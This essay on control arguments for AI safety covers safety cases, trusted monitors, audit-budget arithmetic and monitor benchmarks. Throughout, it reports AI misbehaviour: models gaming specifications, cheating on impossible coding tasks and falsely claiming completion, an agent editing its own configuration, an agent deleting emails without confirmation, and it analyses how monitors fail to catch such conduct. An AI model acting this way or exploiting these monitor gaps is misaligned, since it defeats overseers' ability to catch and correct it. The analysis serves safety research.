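# Control-based safety arguments for AI systems whose harmful outputs a monitor may not recognise

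## What does a control argument claim, and what does it ask of a monitor?

A developer uses a control argument to justify running an AI system that may be working against the people in charge of it. The developer assumes that the system is trying to cause serious harm, then tries to show that monitors, human reviewers and other safeguards would stop it in time. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to work from around 2010 on confining an AI and watching its outputs, and adds that researchers have only recently begun to describe such arguments carefully and test them.

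Most of that testing uses harms that somebody thought of beforehand. This is a reasonable starting point for a system that answers customers' questions, but less so for one that people value for producing things nobody anticipated, such as a new program, proof or design. (Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing outputs that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from.) A monitor that learned from earlier designs may have little basis for scoring the danger of a design unlike any of them, and the person who checks the monitor's work may have no better basis. How much this weakens the control argument depends on what the argument requires.

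### Safety cases

A control argument is normally part of a safety case, a larger document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and most recently high-rise housing followed, each after its own disasters. The reasoning was that a regulator can set the goal, but the firm that builds and runs the plant knows best how to reach it, especially where the technology changes faster than the rules. This reasoning also appealed to people thinking about AI.

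*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. In its illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million a year. The scope covers who can use the model, which safeguards are running, and how much the model's abilities can improve before someone must write a new case. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% over the whole period of use as an example threshold. If that period is a year, their threshold is ten thousand times looser, so neither number is a reliable standard.

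The burden of proof matters more than the threshold. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. The developer must therefore explain why its tests would have revealed a problem if there were one, as well as report that they revealed none.

Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that safety cases often leave out important threats, and that the people who evaluate them may not notice the gap. They propose that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", which argues that the AI system is not safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from the older field of safety assurance, answer in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the UK Ministry of Defence has already reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They also object more broadly that AI safety cases tend to rest on tests of a finished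 model in which nobody found anything wrong. An aircraft engine, they argue, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and firing birds at it is one step among many. This objection has some force against control arguments in particular, because a developer who makes one deliberately sets aside how the system was built.

AI companies have adopted the term "safety case" with reservations. In guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, September 2026). By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among its new processes (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

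### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four families, which they explain by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

An inability argument claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The developer supports it by choosing safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks and showing that the system fails at them even after training on how to do them. The argument stops working once systems become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

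In a control argument, the developer claims that the restrictions around an AI system prevent it from doing the great damage it could do without them.

In the third kind of argument, trustworthiness, the developer claims that the system would behave as intended even where it had a clear chance to do harm. The fourth kind is deference, in which people rely on AI advisers that they have reason to think are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

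Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the families in that order as systems grow more powerful. Control therefore has to cover the period when systems are too capable for an inability argument but nobody can yet establish that they are trustworthy. They think control arguments can be very strong in that period. They are more doubtful about how well monitoring, one form of control, will scale to more powerful systems, and rate its scalability "weak" to "moderate".

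### What has to be true

To build this kind of control argument, a developer sorts the users and AI systems involved into trustworthy and untrustworthy, and assumes that the untrustworthy ones will follow the best strategy they have for causing a catastrophe. A red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, then tries to find those strategies and show whether they succeed. The developer must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, because a thief could run the model without safeguards.

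A control argument relies on a person or system that can be trusted. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a "watchdog", more commonly called a trusted monitor, which is a model or program that scores another system's outputs or actions for danger and is believed not to work against its operators. The control argument does not show that the watchdog is trustworthy, so they note that the developer needs a separate argument for that. This is presumably easier to make for a small and familiar model than for the system being monitored. "Trusted" here refers to loyalty, and a loyal monitor can still give a dangerous output a low score.

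For a system whose outputs pass through a monitor, with human auditors reading whatever the monitor flags, the argument comes down to a chain of four premises:

1. The monitor scores harmful outputs above harmless ones.
2. The audit budget, which is the number of outputs that people or costly reviewers can inspect in a given time, reaches far enough down the ranking to take in the harmful ones.
3. The red team was at least as good at causing harm as the system is.
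4. The conditions of the test resemble the conditions of use.

The ranking premise requires only that the monitor score harmful outputs above harmless ones. Scores that are all far too high do no damage as long as the harmful outputs still score highest. The budget premise turns this ranking into protection, and neither premise provides much protection without the other.

The evidence depends mainly on the red-team premise. In a red-team stress test, a team tries to produce harm despite the safeguards, to measure how often the safeguards hold. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, classes the team's failure as negative evidence, and holds that such evidence deserves trust only if there are positive reasons to think the team was capable and had a real incentive to succeed. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will always miss some strategies, so they ask that it be "sufficiently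 competitive" with the system rather than exhaustive.

They think this may be plausible for moderately capable systems, because the red team knows what the countermeasures are, can try one attack after another, and can use AI help of its own. They are less hopeful about systems whose work is beyond what people can reliably evaluate, because such a system might also devise plans that no red team had considered. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which deals with systems that might manipulate the staff around them, places the difficulty earlier, at the point where a system is comparable to human experts. It then becomes difficult to justify the claim that the red team's strategies are the upper limit of what the system could do.

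Clymer and colleagues give a counterargument in a footnote. A system at work cannot spend all its computing power on planning to evade its safeguards, while the red team can, so a system might do superhuman work and still be worse than the red team at planning an evasion. This seems fair for a system that writes routine code. It helps less with a research system, because the developer is giving that system computing power to search for designs that nobody has thought of.

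OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent case in which tests did not resemble actual use closely enough. During limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for very long periods, staff saw failures that the existing tests had not captured. They paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and later restored access under continued monitoring. OpenAI concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. The episode counts against the premise that tests resemble use and somewhat in favour of watching systems while they work, although such an account can only include failures that somebody noticed.

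### The arithmetic of an audit budget

An invented example shows how little room for error the ranking and budget premises leave. A research system produces 100,000 outputs a day, and auditors can read 200 of them. In red-team tests, the monitor flagged 95% of the harmful outputs.

That 95% is the monitor's recall, the share of harmful outputs that it catches. The remaining 5% is its miss rate. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, and here the budget leaves very little room. If the auditors are to read everything the monitor flags, it may flag only

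200 / 100,000 = 0.2% of outputs.

Suppose that 20 of the day's outputs are harmful and that the monitor performs just as it did in the tests. Then the day looks like this:

| | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and read by an auditor | 19 | 181 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 99,799 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 |

The false alarm rate in this table is 181 out of 99,980, or about 0.18%. If it rises to 1%, which would be acceptable in many other settings, the monitor flags about 1,000 harmless outputs along with the 19 harmful ones, and the auditors can read fewer than one in five of the flagged outputs. If they choose at random, they will see about four of the 19. The monitor's recall is still 95%, but the safeguard now catches under 19% of the harmful outputs. The auditors can do better by reading from the top of the ranking, which is why the premise concerns order and requires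 the harmful outputs to be in the top 200 rather than just the top 1,000. A recall figure therefore means little unless the developer also states what share of outputs the monitor flagged when the testers measured it.

The risk from a 5% miss rate depends on what happens after the monitor catches a harmful output. Clymer and colleagues distinguish runtime filtering, which blocks an action before it runs, from "catch-and-contain", in which operators let actions run and shut the system down once they find a bad one. Suppose a single harmful output is enough to cause a disaster. If each catch only blocks one output and the system keeps running, the chance that at least one harmful output gets through in 14 independent attempts is about 51% (1 − 0.95^14). If the first catch ends the deployment soon enough to prevent the disaster, the chance stays at 5% however many attempts the system had planned,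 because the monitor would have to miss the first one.

The chance of harm is lower still if a harmful plan needs several outputs to get past the monitor. With three, it is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. But this multiplication assumes that the misses are unrelated, and Clymer and colleagues worry a good deal about failures that are related. Several monitors may make the same mistakes because their developers trained them on similar data, or the system may find one strategy that fools them all. If the monitor missed an output because it cannot recognise that kind of harm, it will very likely miss the next two as well, and the chance rises back to something like one in 20. If the system produces only harms of that kind, even one in 20 understates the chance, because the 95% catch rate came from attacks of other kinds.

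### What monitoring costs

Audit budgets are small because checking takes substantial resources, even when machines do most of it. For example, in its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI estimated the overhead of its own expanded monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a trained model. The company said the overhead varies substantially between kinds of training and evaluation work.

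The system already saves computing power and staff time by monitoring in stages. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token (every fragment of text it produces) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use far more. People get involved only at the last stage. When the system raises a highest-priority alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

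If monitoring added a fifth to the cost of the invented research system, the extra cost would equal that of producing another 20,000 outputs a day, assuming all outputs cost the same. This covers only the screening. The auditors' 200 daily readings would add a further cost that depends on what they are reading. If each reading took an hour, the work would occupy 25 people working eight-hour days. If each took a working week, which is reasonable for a new proof or an unfamiliar design, it would occupy a thousand. The audit budget is therefore likely to be smaller when outputs are more original, so harmful outputs would have to rank higher to be audited.

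### Who has to recognise the harm

The monitor has to recognise harm. OpenAI wrote in its November post that the effectiveness of monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It gave the example of a model that writes out its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that does not. Diario TI (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company tunes its first screen to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms, and is still evaluating whether this screen detects unknown forms of misbehaviour.

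The auditor has to recognise harm too. If the auditors in the example spot nine in ten of the harmful outputs they read, the 95% drops to 85.5%. If they cannot spot a certain kind of harm, the safeguard catches none of it, even if the monitor ranks every instance at the top. Clymer and colleagues expect monitoring to become difficult once systems do work "that humans can't cheaply evaluate". They imagine testing AI systems on tasks that people can easily grade, then using them to make sweeping progress in biotechnology, where the outputs include long sequences of amino acids that no reader can interpret. They write that such a large change could defeat the monitors and bring out unexpected behaviour in the system at the same time.

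Someone must also score the red-team test. Planted harms are easy to score because the red team can tell the scorer where they are, and this is a real strength of the method. But the red team can only point to harms that it knows it produced. Red teams commonly use an AI model to generate attacks, and such a model can produce things that its users do not fully understand.

Suppose the red team in the example planted 100 harmful outputs and the monitor flagged 95 of them. Suppose the team's model also produced 20 other outputs that were harmful in a way nobody present recognised, and the monitor passed them all. The scorer would record those 20 as harmless, so the reported recall would be 95 out of 100, or 95%, when the true figure is 95 out of 120, or 79%. The reported false alarm rate would also be slightly lower, because the 20 would count as harmless outputs that the monitor correctly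 passed. Repeating the test with the same scorer would not help, because the scorer would make the same errors and report 95% again.

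## In what sense can an output be beyond what a monitor recognises?

In the last example, a scorer recorded 20 harmful outputs as harmless because nobody present recognised the harm. Researchers who study open-ended systems precisely describe a related difficulty, in which an observer cannot predict what a system will produce next. A monitor judges an output that already exists, so this research is relevant to control arguments only to the extent that being unable to predict an output makes it hard to recognise that output as harmful.

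### The definition of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if its sequence of outputs is both novel and learnable to that observer. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner et al., 2026) restates this definition as a basis for thinking about safety.

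The observer watches the system's outputs and tries to predict later ones. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. Let L(t, u) be the average loss when an observer who has seen the outputs up to time t predicts the output of a later time u. The system is novel if

for every t and every u > t, there is some v > u such that L(t, v) > L(t, u).

In other words, suppose the observer stops learning at some moment. Whichever later output you pick, a still later one will be harder for that observer to predict. The system is learnable if

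for all s < t < v, L(t, v) < L(s, v).

This means that an observer who has seen more of the system's history makes better predictions about any given future output.

Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why the definition needs both conditions. A television showing random static is learnable, because a viewer can work out that it is static, but after that it offers nothing new. If somebody keeps switching to arbitrary channels, the viewer keeps seeing new things but cannot use the earlier channels to predict the next one. An open-ended system avoids both problems. Hughes and colleagues describe its effect with a phrase from the researcher Lisa Soros: we will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

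Whether a system counts as open-ended under this definition depends heavily on the observer. One of the paper's examples is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could never learn the principles behind them, a student of aerospace engineering would find them new and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them. The system is open-ended only for the student. The choice of loss function also matters, because it determines which features of an output the observer tries to predict.

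### A monitor that stops learning

Suppose the observer is a frozen monitor, meaning one that nobody updates after a given date. The novelty condition then applies to it directly, so whatever the monitor has seen, for any output you pick, the system will eventually produce another that is harder for the monitor to predict.

This does not mean that the monitor's error grows without limit. Suppose that loss runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a useless one, that time runs in months, and that

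L(t, u) = 1 − 1/(u − t + 1).

In an invented example, a monitor that stopped learning one month ago has a loss of 1/2. After three months the loss is 3/4, and after nine months it is 9/10. The loss keeps rising but never reaches 1, and the system satisfies both conditions. In another system the loss might rise only from 0.10 towards 0.12 and do very little damage. The novelty condition also allows a system to produce a thousand routine programs between one surprising program and the next.

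In the same example, if developers update the monitor every month, its loss on the following month's output is always 1/2. Sheth and colleagues recommend oversight that adapts as the system changes, and this is part of its appeal. But from these updates the monitor only learns what the system tends to produce. To learn which of those outputs were harmful, it needs labels from someone who already knows.

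An update may also fail if the monitor, like the mouse, cannot learn from the system's outputs. This could easily happen with a trusted monitor, which is likely to be a small and familiar model. The scientists who use the research system may find its designs new and instructive, while the monitor finds them new but learns nothing from them, however many it sees. The system would then be open-ended for the scientists but not for the monitor.

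Hughes and colleagues offer some reassurance by pointing out that if an open-ended system's outputs became too complex for people to understand, the system would no longer be learnable for them, and so no longer open-ended. They want its designers to make it help human observers keep understanding its outputs, both for safety and because a system that nobody understands is not much use.

This understanding is of limited help because it may arrive only after several more outputs of the same sort, and the first may already have done its damage. People also learn the features they care about and can miss others. A chemist can learn that a new enzyme reliably breaks down the intended compound, and find each new version easier to understand, without learning what else it breaks down.

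### Unpredictability and safety certificates

Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended systems are "intrinsically unpredictable", which limits anyone's ability to anticipate harm. They contrast these with systems that optimise a fixed reward, where an observer can at least expect high-reward behaviour to be more likely than low-reward behaviour.

The claim is true by definition, since a system that became fully predictable would no longer be open-ended. Whether a particular AI system is open-ended is a question of fact. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues argued that language models trained on fixed datasets were not, although they allowed that a model might recombine ideas in an open-ended way from new material it was given. They counted AdA, an agent trained on a changing supply of tasks in a simulated 3D world, as open-ended, but its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.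 They call such a system finitely open-ended, meaning open-ended up to some time limit. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed. A developer who wants to use a system for six months therefore needs to know how new its outputs will be over that period, and cannot learn this from the definition.

Sheth and colleagues also give a condition for the failure of a safety certificate over time. Let R(t, u) be the harm that an observer with knowledge up to time t expects from the output of time u, and let ε be the largest acceptable amount. Certification fails if, for some t < u < v,

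R(t, u) ≤ ε and R(t, v) > ε.

A safe-looking output does not guarantee that later ones will be safe, so a developer who tests a system's first thousand outputs and then certifies it for a year could miss later harmful ones.

But both of the estimates come from an observer whose knowledge stops at t. In the formula, this observer rates the later output as too dangerous, which is exactly what a working monitor should do. A control argument has to rule out a different failure, in which the estimate stays low and the harm is high. If H(v) is the harm that the output of time v would really do on average, that failure is

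R(t, v) ≤ ε and H(v) > ε.

The definition of open-endedness does not imply that a monitor will fail to recognise harmful outputs, because neither novelty nor learnability involves harm. Even if the monitor could not predict an output, a further argument is needed to show that it cannot recognise the output as harmful.

### Why an unpredictable output can still be recognisable

Prediction and recognition involve different probabilities. The research system in the earlier example produces 20 harmful outputs among 100,000, so before the monitor examines an output, the odds that it is harmful are about 1 to 5,000. Suppose the monitor then receives a program unlike any it has seen and that, under its model, this exact program would appear once in 10^15 harmless outputs and once in 10^9 harmful ones.

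Nobody could have predicted this exact program, whether or not it was harmful. But the harmful group is a million times more likely than the other group to produce it, which raises the odds that it is harmful from 1:5,000 to about 200:1. The monitor therefore ranks it at or near the top.

If the two probabilities are instead equal, because the program does its harm through a feature that the monitor does not associate with harm, the odds stay at 1 to 5,000. The monitor's assessment then gives no basis for placing this program among the 200 that auditors will read. Recognition therefore depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, and is possible even when both are tiny.

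The ratio stays informative when the harm shows in a feature that doesn't change. A program that sends stolen data to an outside computer has to open a connection to it, however original the rest of the code may be. A false proof contains at least one step that does not follow, even if the idea behind it is completely new. (This is why software can check proofs whose ideas nobody anticipated.)

A recent mathematical result shows how much predicting an output can differ from recognising it. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he came to believe that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. It used tools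 from algebraic number theory, and experts were surprised that these were relevant to the question.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof and their reactions to the original in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. OpenAI had asked one of them, Daniel Litt, to check the original proof because he knew some of the number theory. Mathematicians had failed to find such a proof for nearly 80 years, but Litt writes that it did not take him long to convince himself that this one was correct.

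A stable feature helps a monitor only if it is connected to the harm and reasonably rare among harmless outputs. A valid proof may give a fast way to break a common form of encryption, and the monitor cannot detect that danger by checking the proof's validity. A research system that downloads papers opens connections all day, so a monitor that flagged every one would quickly use up the audit budget.

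Somebody also has to have chosen the feature in advance. Sheth and colleagues report that OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a person's computer, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Such changes are easy to detect, and we need no new concept to see why they matter, but people noticed the resulting change in behaviour only two weeks later.

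### Three reasons a harm can go unrecognised

This reference sorts harmful outputs by what the monitor or auditor would have needed in order to recognise them, which none of these papers does. An output may cause a known harm by a new route, be harmful in a way that the monitor or auditor lacks the knowledge to assess, or cause a harm that nobody has a concept for. Any of the three can produce an unforeseen kind of harmful output, meaning a kind that does not appear in the monitor's design, training or testing.

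Sheth and colleagues describe another OpenClaw incident, in which a known harm arose by a new route. A user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on a real email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed its contents and dropped that instruction. The agent continued its task and began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. Sheth and colleagues use the incident to illustrate the unpredictability of open-ended systems, but it doesn't fit that point very well, since the agent lost an instruction rather than inventing anything. Unwanted mass deletion is a familiar harm, so a monitor that checked for unconfirmed deletions could have caught it, but one that checked only for familiar causes, such as a hostile message telling the agent to delete things, would have found nothing wrong.

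Such surprises long predate language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who let programs mutate and compete. In one, researchers were evolving repairs for a faulty sorting program and scored each candidate by whether the items in its output were in order. Evolution produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the automatic test because it contained nothing out of order. Anyone who looked at the output could see that the program did not sort. Checking the result more directly is usually the remedy in such cases, provided that the result appears before the damage is done.

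Missing knowledge is harder to deal with. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments without intending sabotage.

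Bowkis and colleagues give a small example in which everything is visible. An agent writes a test to find out whether a model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test may see the name, realise it is being tested and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it, although it is easy to understand once someone points it out. They add that models can infer who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from something that no reviewer would think to check.

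The same can happen with a collection of results. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is safe. The combined case is strong if the papers are independent, but if they all rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason. A reviewer could read every paper, find no errors, and still approve a model that is not safe.

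Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be worse than human research in this respect, partly because of how developers train the agents. If people reward work that looks right to them, training removes only the errors they notice. The agents in this paper make errors by accident, whereas the system in a control argument could choose the errors that reviewers are least likely to find.

Direct evidence for undetected errors is limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite results showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These failures were all detected, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch. Their case for undetected errors rests mostly on what they expect to happen as tasks get harder. They also accept that science has usually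 recovered from bad judgement through trial and error, but they worry that safety research cannot rely on this, because a wrong answer may lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

When a judge lacks the knowledge to assess an output, a developer can sometimes find another judge who has it. Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician who contributed to the same collection as Litt, says that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the unit distance proof in detail. Another leading mathematician was well able to do so.

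A measurement can sometimes replace the judge. Researchers at Anthropic chose to automate work on AI failures that already have public benchmarks, such as deception, partly because an objective score doesn't depend on fallible human judgement. This seems a sensible place to start, but it leaves out failures that don't yet have a benchmark.

A missing concept is worse, since no existing expert can supply it. Any example has to come from the past. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable. The new gases were neither, and a safety inspector with unlimited time and every textbook then in print would still have approved them. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not show until 1974 that chlorine from these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.

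Knowing that cancer is bad could help the inspector judge the gas only if something connected the two, and a monitor judging an output faces the same problem. One could still describe the gas as only a new route to a known harm, because damage to the ozone layer leads to skin cancer, and everyone in 1930 knew that cancer was bad. Perhaps all harms are known if they are described broadly enough. But a monitor that can recognise only the broad harm may not identify the danger until that harm appears, which could be 40 years too late.

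Bowkis and colleagues describe a possible AI version, in which arguments for the safety of a very capable system rest on concepts that people do not have, or on patterns the system has picked up from more data than anyone could read. Human reviewers could not then identify an error in the argument. Bowkis and colleagues say only that future systems may work like this, and whether they will is uncertain.

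### How novel are the outputs of present systems?

How much a developer needs to worry about missing knowledge and missing concepts depends partly on how original the system is. The unit distance result is probably the best single piece of evidence that AI systems can produce something experts did not expect. OpenAI says the result came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem in particular. The number theorist Arul Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

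Some of his co-authors were less surprised once they saw the details. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's own. He thinks people missed it because finding it required a good mathematician to spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, explore number systems that looked unpromising, and know the right parts of a distant field. In his view, the model succeeded by combining great patience with very wide knowledge of existing techniques.

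Gowers suggests measuring this by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. An early hint here would be to look for a counterexample. This hint carries more information than a choice between two equally likely options, because nearly everyone thought the conjecture was true. Gowers's measure resembles the loss in the definition of open-endedness, with the expert as the observer. He thinks the full series would probably be fairly short, since many of the ideas were already in the literature. He guesses that a related Erdős conjecture, proved by the human mathematicians Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need a much longer series. He does not expect this to reassure anyone for long, and predicts that AI systems will soon solve many problems that people cannot dismiss as easier than they looked.

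How surprising the proof was also depends on whether the observer is a person or an AI system. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many AI agents, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as the OpenAI solution. The researchers ran the system after OpenAI's result, so they chose a problem they knew an AI system could solve, and the paper describes the draft as pursuing a bound, not as a checked proof. Still, the draft suggests that some outputs might be less strange to a monitor built on a different advanced model than to human experts.

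Most research done by AI is much less original than this. Over 12 weeks from August to November 2026, about 900 AI agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 manuscripts on a shared research platform. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that their work was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer novel concepts. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives the scores from a blind comparison of 202 of the agents' papers with human ones. Two AI judges gave the agents an average of 7.05 out of 10 for novelty, against 7.45 for people, and 9.02 for experimental rigour, against 7.00. The agents often chose familiar subjects and made small changes to existing tests, even though they were free to form their own hypotheses within general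 directions set by people.

The gap in the novelty scores is small, and the judges were AI models, so the scores are weak evidence about what would be new to a person. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) adds that the study has not been peer reviewed and covers only research done on computers. It also reports, more importantly for monitoring, that the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases when important review comments were tested by rerunning the code and comparing the data. If that is typical, a monitor that only reads research outputs will often reach the wrong verdict even on ordinary work.

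Smaller studies also found limited originality. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers who had written two machine-learning papers reviewed what AI agents produced in their place. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one of the agents' papers a 2 and the other a 1, and both complained that there was no novel contribution.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, had better results with Station, a system in which several agents imitate a small scientific community. They gave the agents the research questions from three recent papers, withheld the findings and turned off web access. The agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, but only 41.9% on the task that gave them the most freedom. They were better at finding the basic patterns than at explaining them. This measures whether agents can reach results that are new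 to them, which is less demanding than reaching results that are new to everyone.

These averages suggest that fewer outputs leave a monitor with no basis for judging them, but they cannot show that there are none. The novelty condition concerns whether some later output is harder to predict, so a system that mostly produces small variations can satisfy it with one exceptional design. An output may also be unfamiliar to a monitor without being scientifically original. Du and Chung found that their agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers consider uninteresting or unpromising. A monitor trained on human research has probably seen little work of that kind, because people seldom do it.

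## How have monitors done on misbehaviour they were not prepared for?

Researchers can test whether a monitor recognises an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour by leaving that kind out of its training and then testing the monitor on it. They know what they left out, so they can score the answers. This also makes the test easier than real use, because somebody can already name and label the misbehaviour. Real incidents are a better guide in that respect because nobody planned them, but a company can report only the incidents that somebody noticed.

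### A benchmark for monitors

For *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,010 AI models' responses to questions, coding tasks and reasoning problems. They paired each response containing misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same task. A monitor reads the task and one response, then decides whether it contains misbehaviour.

The misbehaviour falls into three categories. One category, safety and permission violations (1,172 responses, including the harmless response in each pair), covers answers that help with harmful requests and code with security holes, among others. The danger in these cases is usually visible in the response itself.

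For sycophancy and bias (962 responses), the researchers asked a model a question with a known answer, then asked again with a misleading hint, such as a user saying he is certain the answer is D. To rule out ordinary mistakes, they kept only the cases where the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it.

In specification gaming (876 responses), a model makes its work look successful without doing what the task intended, for example by writing a program that just outputs the answers the tests expect. To produce such cases, the researchers added temptations to ordinary tasks, such as telling the model that it would get a bonus for finishing that day or that the system would accept the model's own report on whether its tests had passed. A response entered the set only if two reviewers agreed that it was gaming. Yang and colleagues consider this category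 the hardest to catch, partly because people can't easily predict which loophole a model will find.

The 22 models tested as monitors included 12 proprietary and 10 open ones. Most cost less than $10 per million output tokens, since a monitor that reads everything has to be cheap. Miss rates ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.7. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The squared correlation is 0.29, so differences in how readily the models raise alarms account for less than a third of the variation in miss rates. Many of the models had higher rates of both errors than others did. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the few that kept both rates fairly low.

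Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that required the monitor to quote evidence for any accusation. It reduced misses on safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. It helped little with sycophancy, and they suggest this is because a bad influence can spread through a whole chain of reasoning, leaving no single passage to quote. A monitor would also have no single passage to quote from the ten safety papers in the previous section, which all rest on one unproven theory.

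### Training on one kind and testing on another

Examples of misbehaviour are easy to collect when the misbehaviour is easy to provoke, so it would be useful if a monitor trained on them could catch other kinds too. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with about four billion weights, to classify responses. Their full training set had 153,581 examples, and they also trained versions of the monitor on parts of it.

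Training a monitor on insecure code cut its miss rate for insecure code from 59% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming cases in code. A version trained on sycophantic answers to questions missed few cases in almost every category, though it also flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses. After training on the full set, the model missed 70% of specification gaming cases, compared with 49% before any of this training.

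The full training set appears to have contained no specification gaming. Yang and colleagues describe gaming as unseen, and the separate training sets in their appendix cover only safety violations and sycophancy. However, they also write that they collected the training data on the same principles as the test data, which does include gaming. If the training set did include some gaming examples, the result is worse for the monitor, because it failed on a kind of misbehaviour it had been trained on.

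Even with the monitor's success on insecure code, a small audit budget would leave most harmful outputs unread. In the running example, with 100,000 outputs and 200 audits a day, a false alarm rate of 3% means about 3,000 false alarms a day. Suppose all 20 harmful outputs are insecure code and the monitor flags every one. Auditors who pick 200 flagged outputs at random will read only one or two of the 20. They can't start with the most suspicious outputs, because the monitor gives only a yes or a no in this benchmark.

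In the appendix, Yang and colleagues repeat the experiment with a model twice the size and report both error rates in full. The table applies their results on specification gaming in code to the running example. It assumes that all 20 harmful outputs are of this kind, that the benchmark's error rates hold in real use, and that auditors again pick at random from the outputs the monitor flags.

| Training of the monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Flags a day | Harmful outputs that auditors read a day |
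|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.433 | 0.466 | about 46,600 | 0.05 |
| Insecure code only | 0.899 | 0.010 | about 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Full set | 0.779 | 0.007 | about 700 | 1.3 |

Judged by the miss rate, training made the monitor worse, which Yang and colleagues call negative transfer. But the untrained monitor flagged 57% of the gaming and 47% of the harmless code, so it could barely tell them apart. Auditors who relied on it would find a harmful output about every 20 days, compared with about every 25 days if they ignored it and read 200 outputs at random.

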